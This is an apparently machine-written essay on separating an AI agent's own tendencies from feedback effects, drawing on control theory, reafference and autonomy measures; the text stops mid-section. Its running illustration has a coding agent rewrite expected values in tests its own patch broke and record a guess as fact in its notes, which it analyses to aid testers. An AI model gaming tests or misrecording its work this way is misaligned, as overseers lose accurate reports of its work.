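# Measuring an AI agent's intrinsic tendencies when its own outputs feed back as inputs

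## An agent whose outputs return as inputs

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. An AI agent is a language model and the software that runs it repeatedly and carries out its actions. Agents write software, search the web and operate desktop computers, often for hours without a person stepping in.

Because the software runs the model repeatedly, much of what the model reads during a long job is connected to what it wrote earlier. This includes its old messages and notes and the results of its commands, such as error reports, changed files and replies from people. This feedback makes it hard to measure the agent's own tendencies. A log of the run mixes the tendencies the agent brought to the job with its reactions to outside events and to its own earlier work. Engineers face the same kind of problem with aircraft and chemical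 plants, where a controller and the thing it controls affect each other, and biologists face it with animals, whose movements change what they sense.

The *context* is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measures context in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model handles one at a time. The *scaffold* is the software around the model: instructions, tools, memory, and the rule for what returns to the model. Much of the recent literature calls it a "harness". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, treats the two words as near-synonyms.

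### Three turns of a coding agent

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in a program that sends invoices. The task is only an illustration, but the mechanics follow those of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes them. A turn here means one call to the model plus whatever the scaffold does before the next call. (Bolin uses the word for a longer stretch, from the user's request to the agent's final reply.)

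Before the first turn, the scaffold builds a context from its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model writes that the bug looks like a time-zone error and outputs a command to print the file invoice.py. The scaffold runs the command, then appends both the model's text and the file's contents to the context.

In the second turn, the model writes a patch that converts every date to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Above the changed line, it adds a comment that stored dates are in UTC. Nothing in the context supports this, so the comment is a guess. The model also has the scaffold run the tests. The due-date test now passes, but two tests that used to pass fail. Meanwhile, the user, who has not looked at the work, writes that the release is at five and asks the model to keep the change small.

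In the third turn the model reads all of this and rewrites the expected values in the two failing tests, after which every test passes. It also writes in its notes file that dates in this project are in UTC and that some older tests wrongly assumed local time.

At the start of that third turn, the context held the following pieces.

| Piece of context | Arrived before | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and tool list | Turn 1 | Instruction |
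| Request to fix the due-date test | Turn 1 | External input |
| Remark about time zones; command to print the file | Turn 2 | The agent's own text |
| Contents of invoice.py | Turn 2 | Result of the agent's action |
| Patch, comment about UTC, command to run the tests | Turn 3 | The agent's own text |
| Test report with two new failures | Turn 3 | Result of the agent's action |
| Message about the five o'clock release | Turn 3 | External input |

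*External input* is input that the agent's earlier outputs did not cause. *Self-caused input* is input that the agent wrote or that its earlier outputs caused, such as the results of its actions. The standing instructions also come from outside, but they are worth listing separately because they are present from the first turn and normally don't change.

Some of these labels required judgment. A programmer wrote invoice.py long before the run, but its contents count as self-caused because they reached the context only because the agent asked for them. A message from the user is not always external. This one is, because the user had not seen the patch. Had the user written "you have broken two tests", the message would have been a reaction to the agent's work and would count as self-caused. In *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2025) describe it as normal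 in joint work between people and agents for the system's earlier replies to shape the user's requests, which then shape the system's next actions.

### The loop as two rules

A pair of rules covers everything that happened in the example. Write $x_t$ for the context at turn $t$, $y_t$ for the model's output and $u_t$ for whatever external input arrives during the turn. Then

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_t)$$

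$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t,\, y_t,\, u_t)$$

The first rule is the model's *one-step response*, written $\pi$, which gives the probability of each possible output given the context $x_t$. The software draws one output at random according to these probabilities. Each draw contains a smaller loop, because the model produces an output one token at a time and takes the tokens so far as input for the next. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) therefore writes the probability of a whole output as a product of token probabilities. For most purposes, one can ignore this inner loop and treat the output as a single draw.

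The second rule, $F$, covers both the scaffold and the environment. In the simplest scaffolds, $F$ mostly appends. Bolin points out that in Codex each prompt is an exact prefix of the next. The model's output returns by two routes. The scaffold copies the text into the context, and it also sends any command in the text to the environment, which returns a result. *Darwin Mobile Agent* separates the two with a parser that extracts the executable command from the rest of the text. The remark about time zones in the first turn took only the first route. It changed no file, but it was still in the context when the model wrote the patch.

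This is a simplification, because $F$ also depends on things outside the context, such as the files on the disk. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a fuller version in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Their scaffold keeps a state $s_t$, which includes any saved memory, and the model receives only a context $c(s_t)$ built from that state. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) points out that the model therefore cannot distinguish two scaffolds that always build the same prompts, even if their internals differ. A tester with a complete record of $x_t$ has everything about the run that the model's next output can depend on, even if the record leaves out much of what $F$ will do afterwards.

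Control engineers distinguish between closed-loop and open-loop systems. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the companion site to a textbook on feedback, defines a system as closed loop when its parts form a cycle and open loop when that cycle is broken. For agents, a *closed loop* means that the agent's outputs affect its later inputs, as they do when the coding agent is at work. In an *open loop*, the tester fixes the inputs in advance. For example, a tester could present the recorded context from the third turn to the model a hundred times and collect the outputs without executing any of them. This is open loop even though the context is full of the agent's own writing, because nothing the model writes now changes what it will read next.

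An *unforced loop* is a closed loop that receives no external input after the start, so $u_t$ drops out of the second rule. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the simplest version, in which a fixed prompt template wraps each output to form the entire next input. An agent that runs with no task and no user comes close to an unforced loop.

### Fixed weights, changing behaviour

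Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine $\pi$. They do not change during an ordinary run. If the same context came up at the first turn and the five-hundredth, the model would give each output the same probability. In practice the same context does not come up again because $x_t$ keeps growing, so the output probabilities can change from turn to turn even though $\pi$ stays fixed.

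This is enough to make behaviour drift. *Agent Drift* (2026) gives the example of a needlessly wordy reply that enters the history, sets a precedent, and makes further wordy replies more likely. The coding agent's guess about UTC could work in the same way. It began as a remark, and by the third turn it also appeared in a code comment, stated as fact. A model that reads the comment has no sure way to tell that it started as a guess. Text from other sources can also cause drift. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that models' stated beliefs and actions can both shift as they read more material.

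Every model has a limit on how much it can read at once, but some scaffolds let the history grow unchecked. Seven of the eleven that Barbaste and colleagues examined have a model summarise the history once it passes a threshold, which developers call compaction. Google's Gemini CLI does so when the history exceeds half of the model's limit, and keeps the latest 30 per cent word for word. OpenCode, an open-source agent, gives the model the previous summary to update, so over a long job the model repeatedly revises its own summary.

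Compaction makes the labels in the table harder to apply. The user's request was external input, but a summary of that request is the agent's own text, and after compaction the model may have only the summary. In Mistral Vibe, another coding agent, the scaffold puts the user's earlier messages back in next to the summary.

Written memory carries the same process across runs. Models retain nothing between sessions by themselves (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*), so scaffolds save text and load it later. According to *How Claude remembers your project*, Anthropic's documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, each session starts with a fresh context, and the scaffold loads into it the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index of notes that the agent keeps for itself. With a scaffold like that, the line about UTC and the older tests would be in tomorrow's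 opening context before the user typed anything. Because the new run's first context depends on the old run's outputs, a tester who clears the conversation but not the notes has not returned the agent to its starting state.

How much of an agent's past output reaches its later sessions depends on who can write to memory and who checks it. Barbaste and colleagues report that in Codex, a background agent condenses records of recent sessions into stored memories without asking anyone. Gemini CLI also has an agent that mines old transcripts, but its drafts stay in an inbox until the user reviews them, so the user might catch a mistaken lesson. The same model could therefore carry an error forward for weeks in one product and lose it within a day in another.

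### Who wrote it, what caused it, what would happen elsewhere

People who discuss an agent's "own" behaviour may be asking who produced a text, what caused a behaviour, or what the agent would do in other circumstances. These questions are easy to confuse, and the coding agent example shows why they should be kept separate.

Who wrote a string of words depends on its history, which a good log will usually record. The context itself is a less reliable guide because, as *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) points out, every entry in it has the same form and only a role header marks whose it is. That header can differ from the actual author. For example, Claude Code reads project instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, which the user can ask the agent to write, and the scaffold then delivers the file as a user message. Similarly, if the coding agent opens invoice.py again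 the next day, its own comment about UTC will arrive as tool output, surrounded by lines that a programmer wrote.

The agent wrote the new tests, but the causes of the rewriting also included two failures produced by its own patch, a scaffold that allowed changes to test files, and perhaps the user's message about the release. These causes may have acted jointly, in which case the rewriting can't be divided into a separate share for each. Biologists have long used a similar distinction, calling a sensory effect of an animal's own action reafference and an effect of outside events exafference. In *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021) stress that the terms apply to episodes, not sense organs. An animal's gravity sensor can respond to a tilt whether the animal turned itself or a wave turned it. Similarly, the agent's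 test report could have read the same if a colleague had broken the two tests.

Questions about what the agent would do in other situations are questions about its *dispositions*. A disposition is a property that consists in how a thing would behave under specified conditions, as fragility consists in how a glass would behave if someone struck it. Would this agent rewrite tests if it had no deadline, or if it hadn't caused the failures? Would it look for a workaround if the scaffold made the test files read-only? The log covers none of these situations, and we can't work out the answers just from knowing who wrote what, or even what caused what on this occasion.

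Whether the agent wrote a piece of text and whether the behavior is typical of the agent are separate questions. The agent wrote the changes to the tests, yet it might hardly ever rewrite tests in a run where its first patch was sound. Now suppose the project file had contained a line from the user forbidding changes to tests, and the agent had obeyed. The restraint would have an external cause, but the agent's readiness to follow such instructions could still be among its most dependable traits and hold under almost any scaffold.

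This matters to testers because they want to predict how an agent will behave in use. A tester might watch many runs like the example and report that the model tends to tamper with tests. The developers then ship a scaffold that, before calling the model again, undoes any patch that broke a passing test. The two failures never enter the context, and the tampering may largely vanish, although the weights are the same. A tester can also underestimate tampering. Short runs with empty notes may show none, while users, whose agents start each morning by reading that some older tests are wrong, may see a good deal.

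Zhang and colleagues make this complaint about benchmark scores, which leaderboards credit to the model alone even though the model and scaffold produce them together. They ask testers either to hold the scaffold fixed when comparing models or to vary it on purpose and report how much it matters. That seems right, and it applies at least as much to tendencies. But they go too far in treating adaptation and recovery from errors as properties of the scaffold and not of the model. In the two rules, $F$ determines whether an error message reaches the context, and $\pi$ determines how likely the model is to repair the fault, ignore it or rewrite the test. A tester needs to know both to predict how the agent will behave under a new scaffold.

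## What it means for behaviour to come from the agent itself

A tester who reports that an agent did something "by itself" needs a rule for separating the agent's contribution from everything else. Control theorists separate the effects of a system's starting state from the effects of its input. Biologists separate the sensations an animal causes from its other sensations. Several statistical measures quantify how well a thing's past predicts its future. These rules can give different answers for the same run, and the tester must decide what counts as the agent before using any of them.

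### Starting state and input

Take a system whose whole state is one number, $x(t)$. At each step it keeps 80 per cent of its value and adds an external input $u(t)$:

$$x(t+1) = 0.8\,x(t) + u(t)$$

With $x(0) = 10$ and an input of 1 at every step, the state falls to 9, 8.2, 7.56, 7.05 and, at $t = 5$, 6.64. Two more runs separate the effect of the starting value from that of the input. With the input off, the starting value shrinks to $10 \times 0.8^5 = 3.28$. With the input on and a starting value of zero, the state rises to $1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 = 3.36$. The two results add up to 6.64, and the same would happen for any starting value and any input, because the system is linear, meaning that its rule only scales the state and adds the input.

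If agents were linear, a tester could easily find the effect of the input by recording a run with the input off, which is an unforced loop, and subtracting it from any working run. Even then, the effect would depend partly on the system. If the state kept 50 per cent of its value at each step instead of 80 per cent, the same input would contribute 1.94 by $t = 5$, because less of each past input would remain.

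The split fails once the state and the input multiply each other. Let

$$x(t+1) = x(t)\,(1 + u(t))$$

with $x(0) = 1$ and $u = 1$. The state doubles at each step and reaches 8 after three. With the input off it stays at 1, and from a starting value of zero it stays at 0. The parts sum to 1, so 7 of the 8 units appear only when the starting state and the input are both present.

If we assign the 7 by adding the causes one at a time, the result depends on the order. Setting the starting value first gives 1, and switching on the input then adds 7. Switching on the input first adds 0, and setting the starting value then adds 8. The starting state's share is therefore 1 or 8, and nothing about the system makes either figure more correct.

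Language-model agents resemble the doubling system more than the linear one. Suppose an agent has just changed one file, the user writes "now do the same everywhere else", and the agent edits forty files. Given the same message in an empty context, the agent would only have asked a question, and without the message it would have stopped. Factorial experiments, which run every combination of starting state and input, can measure the size of this joint effect, but they can't divide it between the state and the input.

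### Sensations that an animal causes

Biologists distinguish reafference, the sensory effects of an animal's own actions, from exafference, the sensory effects of outside events. The distinction comes from a puzzle about flies. In *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950) studied the fly *Eristalis* inside a cylinder painted with vertical stripes. When the cylinder rotated, the fly turned with it, a reflex that steadies its view. When the fly turned of its own accord, the stripes also swept across its eyes, but the reflex did not turn it back.

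The fly did not ignore what it saw while turning. Experimenters rotated its head by 180 degrees about the body's long axis and fixed it there with wax, which reversed the horizontal direction of the motion it saw. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* reports that the fly then circled in either direction in the light but moved almost normally in the dark. If it had ignored its vision while turning, it would not have circled in the light.

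Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed that the brain sends a copy of each motor command, the *efference copy*, to its visual system. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes how this would work in flies. When a normal fly turns left, the scene sweeps right, and the copy cancels this expected motion. When a fly with a rotated head turns left, the scene sweeps left, so the copy adds to the motion. The fly reflexively turns further left to follow the scene, which produces more leftward motion, and it keeps circling.

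The experiment does not prove that the copy exists. According to *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation* (Heisenberg and Wolf, 1979), Mittelstaedt pointed out in 1951 that an internal urge to turn, added to the ordinary reflex, would produce the same behaviour. Rotating the head reverses the sign of the feedback, so a loop that opposed turning now amplifies it. In *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory*, Powers (2010) also prefers a feedback loop. In the 1950 model, whatever remains after the subtraction goes to higher brain centres as information about the outside world. Powers treats that remainder as an error signal that should drive the muscles, and shows that rerouting a few connections turns the model into a standard feedback controller.

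Better evidence for a copy of the motor command came later. Heisenberg and Wolf glued fruit flies to an instrument that measured their attempts to turn, and moved the scene around them during spontaneous turns. The flies did not respond to motion in the direction that their own turn would have caused, but they made a fast, strong turn in response to motion in the opposite direction. Suppressing all vision would have removed the response to motion in either direction. Kim, Fenk and colleagues then recorded motor-related signals in nine of the visual neurons behind the reflex, in *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system* (2016).

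People testing agents can mistake a plain feedback loop for a system that keeps track of its own actions. For example, a coding agent that correctly attributes a test failure to its patch may only be reading the patch and the test report together.

Fukutomi and Carlson describe recordings from bats whose brains responded less to their own calls than to playback of the same calls at the same loudness. A language model cannot respond differently to its own text and an identical copy unless the context marks which is which. The probabilities of its next output depend only on the context, so they are the same whether the model wrote the text or a tester pasted it in under the same role header.

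The scaffold records every command exactly, but recognising self-caused input also requires predicting what each command would change. For the coding agent, a tester can do this by running the tests on the unpatched code. If they pass there, the patch caused the failures. This comparison gives the wrong answer if a colleague has made a change that would break the same tests, because the tests then fail with or without the patch, even though the patch alone would have broken them.

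Self-caused input can also be worth keeping. Fukutomi and Carlson point out that a weakly electric fish's own electric pulses are noise when it listens to other fish, but the signal when it senses nearby objects. Similarly, a test report is useful to a coding agent because it reflects the agent's own patch. Jékely and colleagues treat self-caused sensation as a central part of perception, not only as a disturbance the brain must cancel.

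### Scores based on prediction

Several researchers have tried to calculate autonomy from records of behaviour. Seth defined *G-autonomy* in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), using the economist Clive Granger's idea that one series causes another if its past improves predictions of the other's future. Here the question is whether a series improves predictions of itself. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, give the formula. First predict the series $X$ from the past of the environment $Z$ alone, and call the error $\varepsilon$. Then predict it from the past of both $Z$ and $X$, and call the error $\varepsilon'$. For a single variable,

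$$\mathcal{A}_{X|Z} = \ln \frac{\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)}{\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon')}$$

A score of zero means that the series' own past adds nothing to the prediction, and a high score means that it removes most of the remaining error. In Seth's simulation of predators and prey, evolution raised the score.

A hidden common cause can make the score misleadingly high. Suppose $X$ has no memory and copies an outside quantity $w$ that the log omits, where $w(t+1) = 0.9\,w(t)$ plus random noise of variance 1. Predicting $X$ without its own past gives an error variance of $1/(1 - 0.81) = 5.26$. Including its past reduces the error variance to 1, so the score is $\ln 5.26 = 1.66$. A system that retained 90 per cent of its own state would get the same score. Adding $w$ to the log reduces $X$'s score to zero. An agent that answers tersely whenever its user is terse would look autonomous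 in the same way if the log contained only the agent's side. Barrett and colleagues offer a correction for unmeasured influences on Granger causality, but it works only when the influence affects all the measured variables about equally.

A clock is an extreme case because its past predicts its future perfectly, so the error variance in the denominator falls to zero and the score has no upper limit. *Causality Networks* (2014) notes more generally that once a series determines its own future, Granger's method cannot find any other cause for it. An agent that the scaffold wakes every hour to write down the time would have an unlimited score if the log omitted the scaffold's timer. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) objects more broadly that Granger causality is not strictly causal and that the results depend on the choice of variables and regression method.

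Bertschinger and colleagues had already proposed an information-theoretic score in *Autonomy* (2008). It uses mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, which is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. If $S_n$ is the system's state at step $n$ and $E_n$ the environment's, the score is

$$A = I(S_{n+1};\, S_n \mid E_n, E_{n-1}, \ldots)$$

This is the information that the system's present state gives about its next state beyond what the environment's history already gives. For normally distributed data, G-autonomy is twice this quantity when both use the same stretches of history and natural logarithms. This follows from the same algebra that Barrett and colleagues use to relate Granger causality to transfer entropy. The same clock and the same hidden cause therefore make both scores misleading.

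Conditioning on the environment makes sense if the system cannot influence it. If the system fully controls its environment, *Autonomy* recommends ignoring the environment's history and using $A^* = I(S_{n+1};\, S_n)$. When each influences the other, as with any agent at work, the data leave it ambiguous which of them caused a correlation. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, show this by splitting the same total in two ways, here with one step of environmental history:

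$$I(S_{n+1};\, S_n, E_n) = A^* + I(S_{n+1};\, E_n \mid S_n) = A + I(S_{n+1};\, E_n)$$

The first split attributes as much as possible to the system and leaves the rest to the environment, while the second does the reverse. This is the same order problem as in the doubling system. Suppose that $S_n$ and $E_n$ are independent fair coin tosses and that the next state is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Neither coin alone gives any information about the next state, but together they determine it. The same system therefore scores zero on $A^*$ and one bit, the maximum, on $A$.

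Bertschinger and colleagues also define a causal version for cases where one knows which parts influence which. It uses the probabilities that result from setting the system's state. This resolves the ambiguity about mutual influence, but not the coin example. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, gives a related reason for intervening. Scores from observed activity depend on the task environment the agent ran in, so they are not intrinsic to the agent.

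*Directed information*, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, measures flow in each direction instead of giving one autonomy score. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) applies it to language models. If $X_i$ is the input at turn $i$, $Y_i$ is the output that follows it, and $X^i$ and $Y^i$ are the histories up to that turn, then

$$I(X^n \to Y^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X^i;\, Y_i \mid Y^{i-1})$$

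A high value means that the inputs so far, combined with earlier outputs, predict each output better than earlier outputs alone. An analogous sum gives the flow from earlier outputs to later inputs, and the two flows add up to the ordinary mutual information between the histories, as *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) explains. Ordinary mutual information therefore overstates the influence of the inputs on the outputs whenever there is feedback.

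Suppose an agent chooses each output by a fair coin toss, ignoring its input, and the scaffold returns each output as the next input. Over ten turns, the input and output histories share nine bits of information, which could be mistaken for a strong effect of the input on the agent. Directed information is correctly zero from input to output and nine bits from output to input.

Directed information can still be positive when two agents share a cause but don't influence each other. Suppose two agents sort the same stream of random support tickets, with one agent a turn ahead of the other, and each ticket belongs in one of two equally likely folders. The directed information from the leading agent to the trailing one is then about one bit per turn, although neither reads anything the other writes.

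### A note, an error and a message

The scores look different on a real agent, where much of the input is its own earlier output. Suppose the coding agent chooses at random between UTC and local time in its first session, records the choice in its notes file, and follows the file in every later session. The note is self-caused under the reafference test, but the informational scores differ on how autonomous the choice is. Each session's choice predicts the next perfectly, so $A^*$ is one bit. But someone who has read the file learns nothing more about the next choice from the previous one, so $A$ is zero. Directed information from the file to the agent is also zero, because the agent's earlier outputs already predict its later ones, even though the agent would follow the file if a colleague edited it overnight.

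The linear split also depends on whether the notes count as input or as part of the agent. Let $x$ be the strength of some habit, such as wordiness, with a starting value of 10. Each turn, 80 per cent of $x$ carries over through the conversation, and a notes file that the agent keeps rewriting returns another 10 per cent. After five turns, $x$ is 5.9. If the notes count as input, 3.3 of this comes from the starting state and 2.6 from input. If they are part of the agent, the system retains 90 per cent of $x$ each turn with no input, so all 5.9 comes from the starting state.

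The two test failures that followed the agent's patch depended on both the patch and the old tests. Either alone would have produced no failures, so adding their separate effects gives zero instead of two. The reafference test counts the failures as self-caused, since the unpatched code passed. The statistical result depends on what varied in the log. If the tester collected many runs with different patches and the same tests, all the information in the reports comes from the agent, but if the patch was fixed and the tests varied, all of it comes from the environment, even though the code and the tests interact in the same way in both cases.

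A message from another copy of the model is harder to classify. Suppose a second copy reviews the project and writes that the old tests wrongly assume local time, and the coding agent then rewrites those tests. Like a user's message, the reviewer's message is self-caused if the reviewer was responding to the patch and external if the reviewer had read only the original code. The wording could be the same in both cases, and the coding agent might have written the same message in the reviewer's place.

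Duplicate data can make prediction scores misleading. Barrett and colleagues note that if someone adds an exact duplicate of a G-autonomous variable to the data, the original no longer appears autonomous, because the duplicate's past predicts everything that the original's past does. The pair still scores as autonomous when treated as a single unit. So if two copies of a model produce the same series of outputs, adding the second copy's log to the environment would reduce the first copy's score to zero, even though the first copy hasn't changed.

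### Where the agent ends

All these verdicts depend on where we draw the agent's boundary. The table shows how we would classify the three inputs under four boundaries, assuming the other copy wrote its message without seeing the agent's work.

| What counts as the agent | Its own note | Error from its own code | Message from a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single call to the model | External input | External input | External input |
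| One agent with its context and notes | Part of the agent's state | Self-caused input | External input |
| That agent and its files and tools | Part of the agent's state | Part of the agent's state | External input |
| All running copies, with their contexts and notes | Part of the agents' state | Self-caused input | Part of the agents' state |

*Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) casts doubt on using measures based on correlations over time to find the right boundary from data, because they do not separate the system's contribution from the environment's. Krakauer and colleagues are more hopeful about finding the boundary from data. They start with a small system, add variables one at a time, and keep those that improve how well the system predicts its own future.

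As they show, however, neither $A$ nor $A^*$ can fall when the system grows. Adding an unrelated file that nobody reads would raise $A^*$ by one bit if the file permanently stored a random bit, because its current contents predict its future contents. Krakauer and colleagues therefore also look for a drop in non-closure, the extra information about the system's next state that comes from outside. This requirement rightly excludes the unread file, but it would also exclude the notes file in the UTC example, which is the only thing that carries the agent's choice from one session to the next. The notes file always matches the agent's last choice, so non-closure is already zero before the file is added, and $A^*$ stays at one bit afterwards.

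It seems better to choose the agent's boundary based on what the tester wants to predict. A company that will run one agent for months, with its notes intact, should count the notes as part of the agent. If a thousand copies will work together, the group may be the right unit. Developers who plan to put the same model into a new scaffold need a boundary around the model alone.

For those developers, the prediction scores leave out what matters most, the influence of the model's weights. The weights are constant within a run and across runs of the same model, so they carry no information in these calculations, however much they shape the behaviour. The meaning of autonomy in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) fits better. There, a mechanism is autonomous if it stays the same when its inputs change or when someone intervenes elsewhere in the system. The one-step response $\pi$ meets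 this condition in an ordinary run, and would do so even for a model that only repeated its input. Under this definition, the way the model responds to each context belongs to the model, whoever wrote the context. A tester who adopts this definition has to learn $\pi$ across many contexts, and a log of ordinary work may not be enough to identify it.

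## Why watching a closed loop may not identify the agent

Engineers call working out a system's rule from a record of its inputs and outputs *identification*. A property is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if enough of that data would determine it uniquely. In a closed loop, the system's outputs help set its inputs, so the record contains only the input-output pairs the loop produces. Two quite different systems can then produce the same record, and a longer record of the same kind won't distinguish them.

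### Two agents with one record

Suppose a user and an agent exchange messages. Let $y(t)$ be how much longer than usual the agent's reply is at turn $t$, with a negative value for a short reply. Let $u(t)$ be the user's reaction, positive if the user asks for more detail and negative if the user asks for less. The agent obeys

$$y(t) = g\,u(t-1) + v(t), \qquad v(t) = c\,v(t-1) + e(t)$$

Here $g$ is the strength of the agent's response to the user. The term $v(t)$ is the part of the length that does not depend on the user, and $c$ is the share of it that carries over to the next turn. The term $e(t)$ is white noise, which is random variation that is unrelated from one turn to the next. The user always asks for a correction as large as the excess, so $u(t) = -y(t)$.

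Agent A, with $g = 0.5$ and $c = 0.5$, goes halfway towards what the user asks for, and its own long-windedness tends to persist. Agent B, with $g = -0.5$ and $c = -0.5$, moves in the opposite direction to the user's request, and its own variation tends to alternate between long and short.

To find what the record looks like, put $u(t-1) = -y(t-1)$ into the first rule, which gives $v(t) = y(t) + g\,y(t-1)$. The same holds one turn earlier, so $v(t-1) = y(t-1) + g\,y(t-2)$. Substituting both into the second rule gives

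$$y(t) = (c-g)\,y(t-1) + cg\,y(t-2) + e(t)$$

For both agents $c - g = 0$ and $cg = 0.25$, so both produce

$$y(t) = 0.25\,y(t-2) + e(t)$$

If the noise is equally large in both, every sequence of replies is exactly as likely from A as from B. The user's messages add no information because they are always $-y(t)$. No statistical method can tell the agents apart from this record, even with knowledge of the user's rule, because the derivation already used that rule. The record does determine that one of $c$ and $-g$ is 0.5 and the other is $-0.5$, but not which is which.

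A simple regression of each reply on the user's previous message would give a slope of zero for both agents, because neighbouring replies are uncorrelated. In agent A, a long reply has two effects that cancel on average. The agent's persistence makes the next reply longer, and the user's complaint makes it shorter by the same amount. A tester who saw only the zero slope might wrongly conclude that agent A ignores the user.

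The difference matters once the agents get a different user. Suppose the new user encourages whatever the agent just did, so that $u(t) = +y(t)$. The correlation between successive replies is then 0.8 for A, which goes through long spells of wordy replies and long spells of brief ones. For B the correlation is $-0.8$, so it alternates between wordy and brief replies.

The tester can resolve the ambiguity with *excitation*, which is external variation added to the loop to measure the agent's responses. Suppose the tester tosses a coin each turn and, depending on the result, adds a request for a longer or shorter reply to the user's message, so that $u(t) = -y(t) + r(t)$, with $r(t)$ equal to 1 or $-1$. The coin toss is independent of the conversation, so $r(t-1)$ is independent of $v(t)$ and can affect $y(t)$ only through the agent's response. The covariance of $y(t)$ with $r(t-1)$ is therefore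 $g$ times the variance of $r$. This covariance is 0.5 for A and $-0.5$ for B.

If $e$ also has a variance of 1, about a hundred turns would typically put the estimate of $g$ within 0.1 of its true value. With requests a tenth as large, the same accuracy would take about ten thousand turns.

### What common methods return

Engineers often estimate a system's response separately for slow and fast variation, a technique called spectral analysis. At each frequency they divide a measure of how input and output vary together by the strength of the input. The technique works well in an open loop. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, a lecture course at Linköping University in Sweden, gives the value that the estimate approaches in a closed loop as data accumulate. Write $G$ for the system's response to its input and $F$ for the feedback path, so that $u = r - Fy$, and write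 $\Phi_r$ and $\Phi_v$ for the strengths of the excitation and of $v$ at a given frequency. The limit is

$$\frac{G\,\Phi_r - \bar F\,\Phi_v}{\Phi_r + |F|^2\,\Phi_v}$$

where $\bar F$ is the complex conjugate of $F$. (Enqvist's slide prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the input spectrum on an earlier slide shows that it should be a plus.) With no excitation, $\Phi_r$ is zero and the expression reduces to $-1/F$. The system's own response $G$ has dropped out entirely, and the estimate is minus the inverse of the feedback path.

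In the example $F = 1$, so the method returns $-1$ for both agents. This describes the data accurately, since $u = -y$ implies $y = -u$, but it is just the user's rule rearranged to give $y$ in terms of $u$. The simple regression returned zero because it used only the user's previous message and so missed this same-turn relation.

A little excitation does not fix the method. For slow variation, agent A's true response is 0.5. If the excitation has the same variance as $e$, the spectral estimate is $-0.7$, which has the wrong sign. With sixteen times that variance the estimate is 0.2, and with a hundred times it is 0.44. The estimate can also be wrong when its error bars are narrow. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) has students apply spectral analysis to 10,000 measurements from a loop whose true equations they know. At finer frequency resolutions,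 the estimate shows a peak that the real system lacks, and the calculated uncertainty for that peak is low.

Failures like these once led to confusion about whether identification in a closed loop was possible at all, according to Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1977), in *Identification of processes in closed loop*. Their answer was that it often is, with the right method and the right experiment. A conference version by Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) includes a case that is worse than the two agents. Suppose the persistence acts on the whole output:

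$$y(t) = p\,y(t-1) + b\,u(t-1) + e(t)$$

If $u(t) = -y(t)$, then $y(t) = (p - b)\,y(t-1) + e(t)$, so we can estimate only the difference $p - b$ from the record. For example, a difference of 0.2 could come from an agent with $p = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, or from one with $p = 0.2$ and $b = 0$, which ignores the user.

Varying the feedback strength can replace an external signal here. Suppose the user reacts with $u(t) = -f\,y(t)$, using one value of $f$ in some weeks and another in the rest. If the coefficient in the record is 0.2 when $f = 1$ and 0.4 when $f = 0.5$, then $p - b = 0.2$ and $p - 0.5b = 0.4$, so $b = 0.4$ and $p = 0.6$. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, shows that the solution is unique whenever the two values of $f$ differ.

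Sometimes the natural feedback is complicated enough to reveal the system without any intervention. Suppose the user of agents A and B reacts one turn late, so that $u(t) = -y(t-1)$. The record then follows

$$y(t) = c\,y(t-1) - g\,y(t-2) + cg\,y(t-3) + e(t)$$

and a tester can read off $c$ and $g$ separately. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), a study of electrical loads, relies on this kind of complexity in the feedback.

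The method depends on an assumption about how far back the agent's memory reaches. An agent that ignores the user but responds directly to its own reply from two turns earlier could produce the same record. Gustavsson and colleagues show that this problem is general. When the feedback is linear, noise-free and unchanging, a system with a longer memory can always match the record, so the data cannot confirm the assumed length. An engineer may have physical reasons to assume that a motor has a short memory, but the assumption would be hard to defend for a language model that reads hundreds of earlier messages.

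### Direct, indirect and joint methods

Engineers have three main ways of using data from a closed loop. The *direct* method fits a model of the system to its inputs and outputs and ignores the feedback. For the two agents, the model would be

$$y(t) = c\,y(t-1) + g\,u(t-1) - cg\,u(t-2) + e(t)$$

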